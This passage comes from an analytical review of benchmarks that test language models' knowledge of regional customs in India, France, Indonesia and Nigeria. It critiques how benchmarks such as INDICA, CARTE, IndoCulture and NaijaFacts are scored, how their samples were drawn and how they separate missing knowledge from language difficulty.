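| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

With five people per country, as on many benchmark panels, the average would mostly reflect who happened to take part. However, benchmark annotators usually report what is common around them rather than their own views, so they may agree more than the table implies. Adding more people would not correct a biased sample, since even a thousand graduates would give a reliable average only for graduates.

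### From averages to individuals

Inferring what individuals are like from the average of their group is known as the ecological fallacy. Suppose again that the intraclass correlation is 0.1 and that answers follow a bell curve in each country. Two countries whose averages are one standard deviation above and one below the mean of all countries differ more than most pairs, yet their distributions overlap by about 74%. If we pick one person at random from each and guess that the person from the higher-scoring country has the higher score, we will be right 68% of the time.

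Two countries with similar averages can also differ in how much their people disagree, and so in how well the average describes them. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on Hofstede's individualism scale, although beliefs and values overall vary more in Brazil.

Defenders of national comparisons generally accept this limit. Hofstede answered critics that the scores were suitable only for comparing nations. *Cultures and Persons* notes that researchers calculate national scores from individual answers, but that the scores do not represent individuals. *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024) treats comparing societies and studying individual minds as separate traditions with different aims.

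Dividing a country into regions does not remove the problem. Taras and colleagues observe that researchers who publish separate averages for regions of Switzerland or Canada often leave out the variation within each region, and so treat the regions as uniform. A benchmark with a separate answer key for each region can also hide this variation. Even if most people in Assam celebrate a festival in a certain way, a particular Assamese family may celebrate it differently or not at all.

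### Values and practices

None of this shows how much everyday practices vary within countries. Taras and colleagues limit their conclusion to values of the kind Hofstede measured. They write that "country may be the optimal proxy" for language, customs and artefacts. The lawyers in Manhattan and Shanghai may share work values but are likely to eat different breakfasts and celebrate different holidays.

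Practices can follow borders closely because schools, laws and national media reach most of a population. Suppose that 95% of people in one country and 20% in another take off their shoes at the door. The intraclass correlation would be about 0.58, far above the figures for values. A benchmark with one answer per country for such a custom would be right about most people.

Other practices depend on local climate, religion or history. Suppose two countries each have a north where 90% of people serve a certain dish at weddings and an equally populous south where 10% do. Half the people in each country serve the dish, so nationality explains none of the variance, while the division between north and south explains 64%. A national answer key would be wrong for half the population whichever answer it contained.

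There is limited evidence on what lies between values and practices. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* reports that when researchers asked people for everyday examples of particular values, the examples usually varied more within countries than between them. Many of the national differences were linked to local circumstances. However, giving an example of a value is different from knowing practices such as when schools close or how to greet an elder.

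Detailed regional data are also scarce. *Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans* describes representative, high-resolution surveys around the world as too expensive, and uses Facebook users' interests to compare regions within the United States and several European countries. Interests may be closer to daily life than ratings of values, but the data cover only people who use Facebook. Researchers have begun to use a more direct method in India, asking people in several regions the same questions about their customs.

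## What do models know about different regions of one country?

For *Common to Whom?* (2026), Madhusudan, More and colleagues put 611 questions about everyday customs to 25 people in India. Every question began with "In your region", and one was about what people most often give new parents as a present. The researchers divided the country into North, South, East, West and Central India and used Prolific to recruit five people from each region who had spent most of their lives there. Each person answered all the questions in their own words, which took between 14 and 46 hours.

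The resulting benchmark, INDICA, covers eight areas of life, including food, festivals, clothing and traffic. Madhusudan and colleagues took the areas from an index that anthropologists use to classify cultures. GPT-4 then drafted questions from the team's examples, and the team edited the drafts.

An answer entered a region's answer key if at least four of the region's five participants gave it. GPT-4o first grouped the answers, and two team members checked every case. At least one region reached a consensus on 515 of the questions, which gave 1,630 regional answers. East India had the fewest (276) and West India the most (354). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the East is more diverse internally. That may be true, but the same five people answered every question there, so one participant with unusual answers would have lowered the region's count.

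Participants in the East said shops offer the most discounts at Durga Puja, those in the South named Diwali and Pongal, and those in the other three regions named only Diwali. When asked about games at the harvest festival, participants in the South named jallikattu, in which young men try to hold on to a bull, and those in Central India named kite flying. Participants in all five regions agreed that the law bans tinted car windows.

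### What the 39.4% counts

INDICA could compare all five regions of India on only 132 of its 515 questions, because on the other 383 at least one region had no agreed answer. The regions gave the same answer to 52 of the 132. This is the source of the paper's best-known result, 39.4% agreement, from which Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mainly regional. As a share of all 515 questions, the 52 make up only 10%.

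The published percentages for each area of life seem to be based on the larger total. They range from 22.6% for traffic to 1.8% for festivals, and all eight could not be below 39.4% if they had the same denominator as that figure. Multiplying each percentage by the number of questions in that area gives 12 questions for traffic, 9 for personal relations, 8 each for education and clothing, 6 for communication, 4 for finance, 3 for food and 2 for festivals, which add up to 52.

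The festival figure therefore means that all five regions reached the same answer on 2 of 109 questions, not that they disagreed on the other 107. Several of the team's example festival questions ask for two things at once, such as a holiday's name and what people must avoid on it, which probably makes it harder for four out of five people to agree.

### Would a uniform country look different?

Five people are few enough that a lack of consensus may be down to chance. Suppose that India had no regional differences at all, and that 80% of people everywhere gave the same answer to a question. The chance that at least four of five randomly chosen people give it is:

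5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.737

The chance that all five groups reach this consensus is 0.737⁵, or about 22%. On the other 78% of questions, a benchmark with INDICA's rules would find no national agreement, even in a country with no regional differences.

| Share of people who give the same answer everywhere | Chance of consensus in one group of five | Chance of consensus in all five groups |
|---|---|---|
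| 60% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 53% | 4% |
| 80% | 74% | 22% |
| 90% | 92% | 65% |
| 95% | 98% | 89% |

In INDICA, all five regions reached a consensus on 132 of the 611 original questions, or about 22%, the same share as in the 80% example. The match is partly a coincidence, because consensus within a single region was less common in INDICA (53% of cases) than in the example (74%). Still, Madhusudan and colleagues told GPT-4 to propose topics using knowledge that at least 70% of a group agrees on. A custom that only just met this standard in every region would reach consensus in all five about 4% of the time.

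Conflicting answers are much better evidence. In the 80% example, even if everyone else shared one other answer, a group of five would settle on that answer less than 1% of the time. The groups would then conflict on about 4% of the questions where all five reached a consensus. In INDICA they conflicted on 80 of 132, or 61%, too many for random variation to explain.

Some of the disagreement between regions may come from a strict rule for matching answers. Madhusudan and colleagues counted two regions as agreeing only if their answers described exactly the same practice. When one region named silk as the right fabric for celebrations and another named silk and cotton, they counted a disagreement. GPT-4o had made a first pass under a looser rule, which required only one shared element. In an appendix, whose counts differ a little from the headline, GPT-4o found agreement across all five regions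 on 75 of 106 questions, and the human reviewers cut this to 49 under the strict rule.

Depending on the rule, the regions conflicted on between 29% and 61% of the questions for which people within each region agreed on an answer. Both figures are far above 4%, so INDICA is good evidence that Indian customs differ by region. It is weaker evidence of how many customs differ, because a different mix of questions would have given a different percentage. The team's example questions include one about the most unusual form of local transport "that may not be found in other regions".

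The five participants may also share more than their region. If all five people from the East were Bengali, for example, their consensus on Durga Puja would describe Bengalis better than people in Bihar or Odisha. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that the South contains several states with their own languages, food and festivals, and that Prolific probably reached mostly English-speaking Indians with good internet access.

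### Half marks for saying too much

Madhusudan and colleagues then tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered each of the 1,630 regional questions 30 times, in one sentence each time. Each question named the region, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Gemini 3 Flash also compared every reply, including its own, with the regional answer key.

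The models were fully correct on 13.4% to 20.9% of the questions and plainly wrong on only 10.6% to 17.8%. The judge marked the remaining 61% to 75% as partly correct. This share was so large because the judge was told to count a reply as partly correct if it added anything to the answer key, "even if the added information is accurate".

The reference answer to one question was that pupils stay in their classroom. A model answered that pupils usually stay while the teachers rotate, though some secondary schools have pupils move for specialised subjects, and it received half marks. Another question was about the ornaments that men in Central India wear every day, and its reference answer listed only rings. Qwen3 VL mentioned a ring, a chain and a wristwatch, and also received half marks.

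When Madhusudan and colleagues examined 100 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's partly correct replies, they found that 89 included the main point but said too much. If those 100 are typical, about 81% of all its replies contained the expected answer. That figure is an upper limit on the model's knowledge, because some of the additions were wrong or contradicted the answer key. When asked which colours people in West India avoid on religious holidays, the model gave a list of colours and days in which the expected answer, black, was hard to find.

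The strict marking also affects the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the second-lowest share of fully correct replies and the lowest share of wrong ones, while Qwen3 VL had the highest share of both. Someone planning a visit would probably prefer the model that is wrong less often, even if it is wordy.

For a given model, the share of fully correct replies varied by only three to five percentage points between regions, with North and Central India slightly ahead. Madhusudan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models' knowledge is shallow for every region. The marking rule could produce the same pattern, because adding details lowers a model's score as much on questions about the North as on those about the East. Scores varied more between areas of life. The models were fully correct on 20% to 32% of questions about traffic but only 5% to 13% of those about clothing.

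### Which region stands in for India?

A second test left out the name of the region. Madhusudan and colleagues selected 79 questions on which at least three regions had distinct answers and turned them into multiple-choice questions about "Indian cultural practices". Every option was correct for at least one region, but the options were not labelled by region, so the model's choice showed which region's custom it treated as the default.

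All eight models chose answers from Central and North India more often than random guessing would. On average, they chose Central Indian answers 37% more often than expected by chance and North Indian answers 21% more often. They chose answers from the West 27% less often, from the East 18% less and from the South 12% less. The paper's abstract gives 30–40% for both Central and North India, which is too high for the North.

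Madhusudan and colleagues report that this lean is statistically significant for every model, but their test treats the 30 runs of each question as separate pieces of evidence. If a model picks "jewellery" for new parents 30 times, that is closer to one choice than to 30. If the models always repeated themselves, the test statistics would need dividing by 30, which would lower them from between 81 and 209 to between 2.7 and 7.0, below the significance threshold of 9.5. The correct values lie between these two ranges, because the models chose with some randomness and saw the options in varying order. Agreement among the eight models doesn't settle whether the lean is significant either, because they all answered the same 79 questions.

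The answer options can also distort the count. In the published example, participants in Central India named jewellery and sweets as the usual present for new parents, but their option lists only "sweets". A model that chooses "jewellery" is counted as choosing North India.

Madhusudan and colleagues suggest three reasons for the lean: Hindi dominates Indian-language text on the web, models split words in smaller Indian languages into less meaningful pieces, and Hindi films and media shape how people picture India. These explanations are plausible, but they did not test them. Hindi film is also an awkward example, because the industry is based in Mumbai, which is in the West, the region whose answers the models chose least.

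### Equal shares or population shares?

The test's baseline is that each region's answer comes up about a fifth of the time. This gives India's regions equal weight, although their populations differ. The table compares the models' choices with each region's share of the population in the 2011 census. These shares are based on the assumption that the regions follow India's official zonal councils, with the north-eastern states added to the East.

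| Region | Average share of the models' choices | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 27% | 25% |
| North | 24% | 13% |
| South | 19% | 21% |
| East | 15% | 26% |
| West | 15% | 14% |

Measured this way, Central and West India get about their share of the models' choices, the North gets nearly twice its share and the East little more than half. These results depend on how the regions are drawn. The councils place Uttar Pradesh, home to a sixth of all Indians, in the Central group. Moving it to the North would give the North 30% of the population and Central India 9%. Under either arrangement, the two regions together have just under 39% of the population and received 51% of the models' choices. The models therefore still favour the North and Centre when population is the baseline, but the comparison does not support the claim that they neglect the West.

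Population shares are not an ideal standard either. Suppose each region had its own custom and a model had to guess which one an unknown Indian user follows. If it guessed each region's custom in proportion to the region's population, it would be right for about 21% of users. If it always guessed the largest region's custom, it would be right for 26%, although by INDICA's measure this would be the most extreme bias possible. For most real questions, the best reply says that the custom varies or asks where the user lives. The test did not allow such replies because the model had to answer with a single letter.

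### France: a gap among small models

Unequal knowledge of regions is clearer for France, at least among small models. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica. Each question has one right answer, three wrong ones and "I don't know", which counts as wrong. An easy question is which forest in Brittany is linked by legend to Merlin's tomb. A harder one is which territory, annexed in 1768, kept Italian in its notarial records until the mid-19th century (Corsica).

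Many of CARTE's questions concern history, the economy, demography or the environment, and only 544 come under culture, traditions and society. One question is which industry was unusually common among mid-sized firms around the town of Oyonnax in 2011. A lifelong resident might know that the answer is plastics, but it isn't a custom. CARTE therefore measures knowledge about regions more than the everyday knowledge that people in a region share.

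Among 32 models with downloadable weights and up to 30 billion parameters, the French model Luciole-23B was the most accurate, at 75.6%. Average accuracy across all 32 was highest for Île-de-France, the region around Paris (63.5%), and lowest for Centre-Val de Loire, just to its south-west (51.7%). Almeida Carneiro and colleagues attribute this gap of about twelve percentage points to uneven coverage in training data, because the pattern was similar in French, European and general multilingual models.

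Population does not explain the ranking well. Corsica has the fewest people of the 13 regions but came second, with an average of about 60%. A mountainous island with its own language and a turbulent history may be easier to distinguish from the alternatives than a region of farmland and châteaux.

The questions may also account for some of the gap, because each region has its own set. Demography was one of the hardest topics and makes up 15% of the questions on Centre-Val de Loire but only 5% of those on Île-de-France. Questions about institutions were the easiest, and Île-de-France has a much larger share of them. One model's score for a single region is also imprecise. With 137 questions on Centre-Val de Loire, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

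Larger commercial models did far better. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about 95%, and two GLM-5.3 models from the Chinese company Zhipu scored 85–87%. On the hardest questions, Gemini got 89% right and no small model exceeded 41%. This gap is exaggerated because Almeida Carneiro and colleagues decided which questions were hard based on the small models' failures.

Gemini had another advantage because an earlier version, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the questions and answers from French documents. Two volunteers checked a quarter of the first batch and judged 89% of them correct, and Claude Opus 5 screened the rest. A newer Gemini may do better on questions phrased by its predecessor, and it may give the same wrong answers as any that remain in the answer key. The GLM scores are therefore a safer guide to a strong model's knowledge of French regions.

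Almeida Carneiro and colleagues give regional scores only for the small models, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains in the best-performing ones. If those models' errors were spread across regions in the same proportions, the twelve-point gap would shrink to about four points for the GLM models and to little more than one for Gemini, which would be too small for most users to notice.

### Famous places and obscure ones

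The gap was larger in Indonesia, though the models tested were older. For *IndoCulture*, Koto, Mahendra and colleagues (2024) hired two residents in each of eleven provinces to write short scenarios with three possible endings. In one, Aldia wears traditional Acehnese clothes at his wedding, and the model must decide whether he carries a *rencong*, a machete or a *sikin* at his waist. The correct answer is the *rencong*, a curved dagger. The writers chose wrong endings that could be right elsewhere in Indonesia, so general knowledge of the country was often not enough.

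The final set has 2,429 items, and about three quarters describe something specific to the province. On these, GPT-4 scored 89.4% for Bali and 81.7% for West Java, but 63.7% for West Sumatra and 63.4% for East Java. Llama 3 70B, then one of the best models with downloadable weights, ranged from 86.7% for Bali to 57.4% for East Java.

Koto and colleagues point to Bali's fame with tourists and West Java's closeness to Jakarta, which probably lead more people to write about these provinces. Population and remoteness matter less than one might expect. East Java has about ten times as many people as Bali, and GPT-4 did better on Papua, at the far end of the country, than on East Java.

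As in France, each place had its own questions. Two people wrote all the items for a province, so if a pair wrote harder questions, models would seem to know less about their province. East Java's items were also the longest, averaging 46 words, compared with 28 for Aceh. The 26-point gap is probably too large for these differences to explain entirely, but how much they explain is unknown.

Koto and colleagues had a second resident of the same province try each item, and discarded those the resident got wrong. The 100% they report for local people is therefore a result of how they built the test, and it makes GPT-4's overall 75.9% look poor.

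GPT-4 scored 69.1% when the prompt gave no location, 71.8% when it mentioned Indonesia and 75.9% when it named the province. Some of its errors without a location therefore occurred because the prompt didn't specify which province's custom to apply, not because GPT-4 lacked information about the custom. Most of the smaller models improved little when given the location, which suggests that they had less local knowledge.

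Knowing a region is therefore different from treating it as the default. *SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) contains 21,853 multiple-choice questions about all of India's states and union territories. Models did relatively well on Delhi and Maharashtra and struggled with Bihar, Jharkhand and north-eastern states such as Sikkim, Arunachal Pradesh and Tripura. Yet Maharashtra is in western India, and the models in INDICA seldom chose that region's customs as typically Indian. Hindi is the main official language of Bihar and Jharkhand, so a shortage of text in smaller languages cannot fully explain the low scores. Maji and colleagues noticed that models tended to do better on states with world-famous cities, which fits the pattern in Bali and Paris.

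### National questions are easier

Three of these benchmarks also contain questions about the country as a whole, so they can be used to estimate how much a national score overstates a model's knowledge of regions.

| Test | National or widely shared matters | Regional matters |
|---|---|---|
| Almeida Carneiro and colleagues, average of 32 small models | 68% | 56% |
| Koto and colleagues, GPT-4, average of 11 provinces | 86% | 72% |
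| Maji and colleagues, GPT-4o | 93% | 80% |

In each case the drop is 12 to 14 points. The figures are probably this close by coincidence, because the tests define "national" differently. In Maji and colleagues' test, national questions ask which country a custom belongs to, and regional ones ask which Indian state. The second task is harder partly because Indian states resemble each other more than countries do. Even so, all three results show lower scores on regional questions. A benchmark made up only of France's national questions would have given Luciole-23B a score of 88.7% and would not have shown its 65.0% on Centre-Val de Loire.

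### Why the tests disagree

Models have scored very differently on two benchmarks of Indian customs. GPT-4o averaged 87% on SANSKRITI, while newer models were fully correct on at most 21% of the questions in INDICA. The tests differ in almost everything but the country they cover.

The benchmarks draw on different sources. Maji and colleagues wrote their questions from Wikipedia, a travel site, a newspaper and similar pages, which are likely to be in the models' training text. One question asks what a *pandal* is at Durga Puja (a temporary structure for worship). INDICA's answers come from what residents wrote about their own lives, and some of these customs may never have appeared on a website. The answer format also matters, since picking the right option from four is easier than writing a sentence that adds nothing to the answer key.

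*No Culture Left Behind* shows that a model can score very high when conditions favour it. Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gathered statements about customs in 1,089 states and provinces around the world from Wikipedia, and had a language model invent false ones. ChatGPT then had to tell the true statements from the false ones. It got an F-score of 93, a measure that combines the share of accepted statements that were true with the share of true statements that were accepted. Human judges approved only 92–93% of a small sample of the statements, so there was little room to do better. One of the false statements is that Bhutanese people wear "Khyenkhor Robes" at festivals, which a model can reject without knowing what people wear in any part of Bhutan.

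A test can therefore cover many regions without measuring local knowledge. *IndoCulture* covers only eleven provinces, but its wrong answer options are real customs from elsewhere in Indonesia, so a model has to know which place each custom belongs to.

The tests also differ on the size of regional gaps, perhaps mainly because of their choice of questions. INDICA used the same questions everywhere and found differences of three to five points, while CARTE and *IndoCulture* used different questions for each place and found differences of 12 and 26 points. The unequal questions may have inflated the larger gaps. Alternatively, INDICA's strict marking may have compressed real differences, since so few replies could earn full marks anywhere. Rerunning INDICA without deducting marks for harmless additions would help to decide between these explanations, and the published answers make this fairly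 easy.

The 26-point gap was measured on GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so it may not hold for newer models. CARTE suggests that strong models from 2026 have learned most of what French documents contain about French regions. But France is wealthy and has detailed statistics and a great deal of published text on every region, so progress there may not carry over to West Sumatra or Tripura. None of these benchmarks compares regions by testing the frontier models of late 2026 on questions written by residents.

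Researchers have started to build regional tests for other countries. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues mention *SaudiCulture* (2025), in which Ayash, Alhuzali and colleagues test models on the regions of Saudi Arabia. *LocalBench* (2025) covers much smaller areas, with 14,782 questions on 526 counties in the United States. It balances urban, suburban and rural counties, which few other benchmarks do, and draws on county newsletters, online forums and neighbourhood statistics. Surveys find that American regions barely differ in their values, but there are still plenty of local facts for a model to miss. Most residents don't know some of these facts either, such as census figures for a neighbourhood.

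Benchmarks that cover smaller regions don't necessarily cover the languages people speak there. *IndoCulture* is in Indonesian, and its editors corrected sentences in which a writer's regional language showed through. CARTE is in French, and INDICA's questions are in English. A model could do well on all three and still be of little use to someone who asks the same questions in Acehnese, Corsican or Tamil.

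## Does a low score mean missing knowledge or trouble with the language?

On XL-SafetyBench, models scored 31 points lower on Turkish customs in Turkish than on American customs in English. The models may know less about Türkiye, or they may be worse at Turkish and overlook details they would notice in English. The knowledge effect is the part of a score gap that arises because a model lacks the fact in every language, and the language effect is the part that arises because the model handles the language of the question less well.

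As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, a benchmark with one language per country cannot separate the two. Suppose that each score is a starting value from which some points are lost because of the country and others because of the language:

score = starting value − country part − language part

XL-SafetyBench covers nine countries besides the United States, each with a different language. If the American score in English is the baseline, each country's difference from it has two unknown parts, one from missing knowledge and one from trouble with the language. That makes 18 unknowns, with only nine scores to work them out from. For Türkiye, the two parts must add up to 31 points, but any split fits the results. More questions in Turkish would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't show how to divide it. An eleventh country with an eleventh language would add one score and two more unknowns.

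### Three countries in five languages

In a crossed design, researchers ask about several countries in several languages, so they can vary the country while keeping the language the same, or vice versa. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to facts about Nigeria. Native speakers and statistics experts at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole based largely on English, then translated them into English. Most of the questions are about population and health, such as the country's fertility rate.

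The team also asked the questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, substituting a close equivalent where a question did not suit one of those countries. The correct answers all come from official statistics. Each model had to answer 1,500 items in its own words (100 questions for each of three countries, in five languages).

The strongest of the eight models were GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Two others, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, were small models adapted to African languages. The table shows the average accuracy of all eight, in percent.

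| Country in the question | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

Both missing knowledge and trouble with the language are visible in the scores. Models score far lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries in the same language (within each column), and their accuracy on the same facts falls from English to Yorùbá (within each row). One question was about the ages of the women interviewed for Nigeria's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey (15 to 49). All eight models answered correctly in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá.

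### Two ways to split one gap

With one language per country, a benchmark might report only the United Kingdom in English (49.2%) and Nigeria in Yorùbá (11.2%), a gap of 38 points. The other cells make it possible to get from one score to the other in two steps, in either order:

- country first: 49.2 falls to 20.1 for Nigeria in English, then to 11.2 in Yorùbá, which gives a knowledge effect of 29.1 and a language effect of 8.9
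- language first: 49.2 falls to 27.5 for the United Kingdom in Yorùbá, then to 11.2 for Nigeria, which gives a language effect of 21.7 and a knowledge effect of 16.3

Both calculations are correct, so even the full table gives no single split. A common compromise, the Shapley value, is to average the two calculations. This assigns 22.7 points to knowledge and 15.3 to language, or about 60% and 40% of the gap. For the other languages, knowledge accounts for more.

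| Language of the questions about Nigeria | Gap from the UK in English | Knowledge effect | Language effect | Knowledge share, averaging both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pidgin | 31.7 | 27.4 to 29.1 | 2.6 to 4.3 | 89% |
| Hausa | 34.1 | 20.1 to 29.1 | 5.0 to 14.0 | 72% |
| Igbo | 36.0 | 21.0 to 29.1 | 6.9 to 15.0 | 70% |
| Yorùbá | 38.0 | 16.3 to 29.1 | 8.9 to 21.7 | 60% |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge lowers scores more than trouble with the language does. They compare the gap of about 30 points between countries in English with the 9-point drop on Nigerian questions when the language changes from English to Yorùbá. This comparison changes the country first and then the language. Their conclusion holds in either order for Pidgin, Hausa and Igbo, but for Yorùbá, changing the language first would make language the larger obstacle.

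The two orders give different results because they measure the drops in points rather than percentages. Switching from English to Yorùbá removes 44% of the correct answers about each country. Switching from the United Kingdom to Nigeria removes 59% of the correct answers in each language. Applying both reductions to the score for the United Kingdom in English gives 49.2 × 0.41 × 0.56, or 11.3, almost exactly the score for Nigeria in Yorùbá. One would expect this if a correct answer requires both knowing the fact and understanding the question, and the two are largely independent. Switching to Yorùbá lowers the score by fewer points on Nigerian questions mainly because the models answered fewer of them correctly in English.

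The models behind these averages also differed widely. On questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 scored from six points lower to three points higher in Nigerian languages than in English. Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 scored 28 to 32 points lower, losing about two thirds of their correct answers. The three strongest models scored 66–79% on the British and American questions in English, but no model exceeded 31% on the questions about Nigeria in any language. The knowledge effect therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, whichever order one uses.

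### How far the Nigerian results reach

Afolabi and colleagues also checked whether the models knew the answers but could not write them in the Nigerian languages. They kept the questions in those languages and asked for answers in English. Average accuracy barely changed, falling by 0.9 points for Hausa and 0.2 for Igbo and rising by 0.5 for Pidgin and 1.9 for Yorùbá. They conclude from this that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know the fact.

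That conclusion is too strong. The models still had to read the question in Yorùbá, and their accuracy, at about 13%, remained seven points below the English result, so they must have known some facts that they failed to produce. Most of the answers are also numbers, which take little Yorùbá to write. The check makes it unlikely that trouble writing the answers explains the low score, but the models may have had trouble understanding the questions.

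The knowledge effect rests on a narrow set of facts, because 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single report on the 2024 survey. A model that had not learned the contents of that report would miss most of the questions. The report came out in 2025, after the release of AfroLlama-V1. Afolabi and colleagues argue that timing does not explain the low scores, since the models answered 9.2% of questions correctly about the 2006 census and 8.6% about the 2024 survey. However, only three questions draw on the 2006 census. The models did much better (59.8%) on eleven questions about the statistical system, such as what TFR stands for (total fertility rate).

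Claude Opus 5 judged all the answers, including its own, and no person checked its verdicts. If it wrongly rejected answers in Yorùbá, the mistakes would look like a language effect. Many of the answers are numbers, which limits this risk. Judging errors also seem unlikely to explain the 29-point gap between the United Kingdom and Nigeria, since both sets of answers were in English.

A more important limit for cultural benchmarks is that knowing official statistics is different from knowing customs. A Nigerian can know how to greet an elder, what to serve at a wedding and when the schools close without knowing the national fertility rate.

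### Everyday life in 15 African languages

Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied material closer to everyday culture in *Afri-MCQA* and named language as the main obstacle. Their benchmark has about 7,500 question-answer pairs in 15 languages from 12 African countries. Native speakers living in those countries supplied pictures of food, clothes, buildings, traditions and daily life. They wrote each question in their own language and in English, with one correct option and three wrong ones, and most also recorded the questions in both. A second native speaker reviewed the material for each language.

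In the main tests, the prompt named the country, and the models either chose an option or answered in their own words. To measure language skill separately, Tonja and colleagues used two existing tests, AfriMMLU for general knowledge and AfriXNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the multiple-choice results for the picture questions and how much scores dropped from English to the African languages on all three tests.

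| Model | Picture questions in English | In African languages | Drop | Drop on AfriMMLU | Drop on AfriXNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% | 76.3% | 2.4 | 10.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2% | 41.5% | 13.7 | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 51.5% | 40.3% | 11.2 | 17.9 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8% | 31.3% | 18.5 | 37.7 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 50.7% | 31.0% | 19.7 | 31.1 | 29.0 |

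Tonja and colleagues call the drops on the language tests "language understanding gaps" and the drops on the picture questions "cultural knowledge gaps". Because the drops on the language tests are larger, they conclude that language is the dominant limitation. But both drops are differences between scores in English and in an African language, so both are language effects, measured on different material. A model that has never learned about a Kenyan dish will fail questions about it in English as well as in Kikuyu, so its missing knowledge will not appear in the drop.

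Missing knowledge would instead show up as wrong answers in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on 21% of the English picture questions, and switching language added only 2.4 points to its error rate. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B was wrong on half of them, and switching added 18.5 points. Some of the English errors may come from misread pictures or unusually hard questions. Estimating the effect of missing knowledge would require similar pictures from a country the models have more knowledge of, but *Afri-MCQA* covers only African countries.

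English scores on AfriMMLU offer a rough substitute. Gemini scored 94% on that test, 15 points above its result on the pictures, which suggests that missing cultural or visual knowledge lowered its score more than language did. For Gemma 3n 4B the difference was 7 points, less than the 13.7 points it lost when the language changed. The comparison is loose because written general-knowledge questions may be easier than questions about pictures, wherever the pictures come from. Tonja and colleagues found no reliable link between the languages in which a model did poorly on the two language tests and those in which it did poorly on the pictures, and they accept that cultural and visual knowledge may also matter.

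The recorded questions give the clearest evidence that trouble with the language lowers scores. When the smaller models heard a question in an African language and had to answer in their own words, they were right only 2–5% of the time. The Qwen models could hardly tell which of the 15 languages they were hearing, so they could not use whatever they knew about the picture.

### Is the difference between customs and statistics?

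Afolabi and colleagues suggest that the two studies can be reconciled by looking at how much models have learned about each subject. Models have learned a lot about everyday culture, so their errors there would come mainly from trouble with the language. Because they have learned few official statistics, trouble with the language would lower their scores on that subject only slightly.

Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá appear in both studies, which allows a rough test. The table gives each model's accuracy on Nigerian questions in English and its average across these three languages.

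| Material and answer format | Model | English | Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday culture, four options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.3% | 80.8% | −0.5 |
| Everyday culture, own words | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.2% | 36.5% | +1.3 |
| Everyday culture, four options | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 48.7% | 30.7% | −18.0 |
| Statistics, own words | GPT-5.6 | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 |
| Statistics, own words | Claude Opus 5 | 28.0% | 23.3% | −4.7 |
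| Statistics, own words | Qwen3 235B | 18.0% | 7.0% | −11.0 |

Gemini lost almost no points on everyday culture, though the explanation predicts a large loss because Gemini had the most correct answers to lose. Qwen2.5-Omni, which had far fewer, lost 18 points. The strength of the model seems to matter more than the subject, since the strongest models lose little on either kind of question and weaker ones lose a lot on both.

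The claim that models know everyday culture well also depends on the answer format. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81% when choosing among four options. When it had to answer in its own words, it was right 35% of the time, not far above the 28% that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored on statistics in the same format. The gap might be wider if the models were equally recent, since Gemini dates from 2025, or if the questions had no pictures.

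One result does favour the proposed explanation. Afolabi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 questions in English about all 54 African countries, and it scored 96% on culture, 98% on politics and 26% on statistics. But they describe the facts the model knew as capitals, leaders and landmarks, which are better documented than wedding food or forms of address. The test also used no other language, so it doesn't show how language affects scores.

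The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Afolabi and colleagues compared countries as well as languages and averaged over several strong models, while Tonja and colleagues compared only languages and tested mostly small models. A team could settle whether a question's subject matters by asking the same models about customs and statistics, for both Nigeria and the United Kingdom, in both English and Yorùbá.

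### Can the local language help?

In the results so far, using the local language has lowered scores or, at best, made no difference. It might also raise them, because people write about their own customs mostly in their own language. The evidence for this from older models is mixed.

Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, reused BLEnD's questions about everyday life. They asked about six places in both English and the local language, and about the United States in all seven languages. Averaged over eight models, accuracy on Chinese customs was 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and accuracy on Indonesian customs was 15.7 points higher in Indonesian. Accuracy on Iranian customs was about one point lower in Persian than in English.

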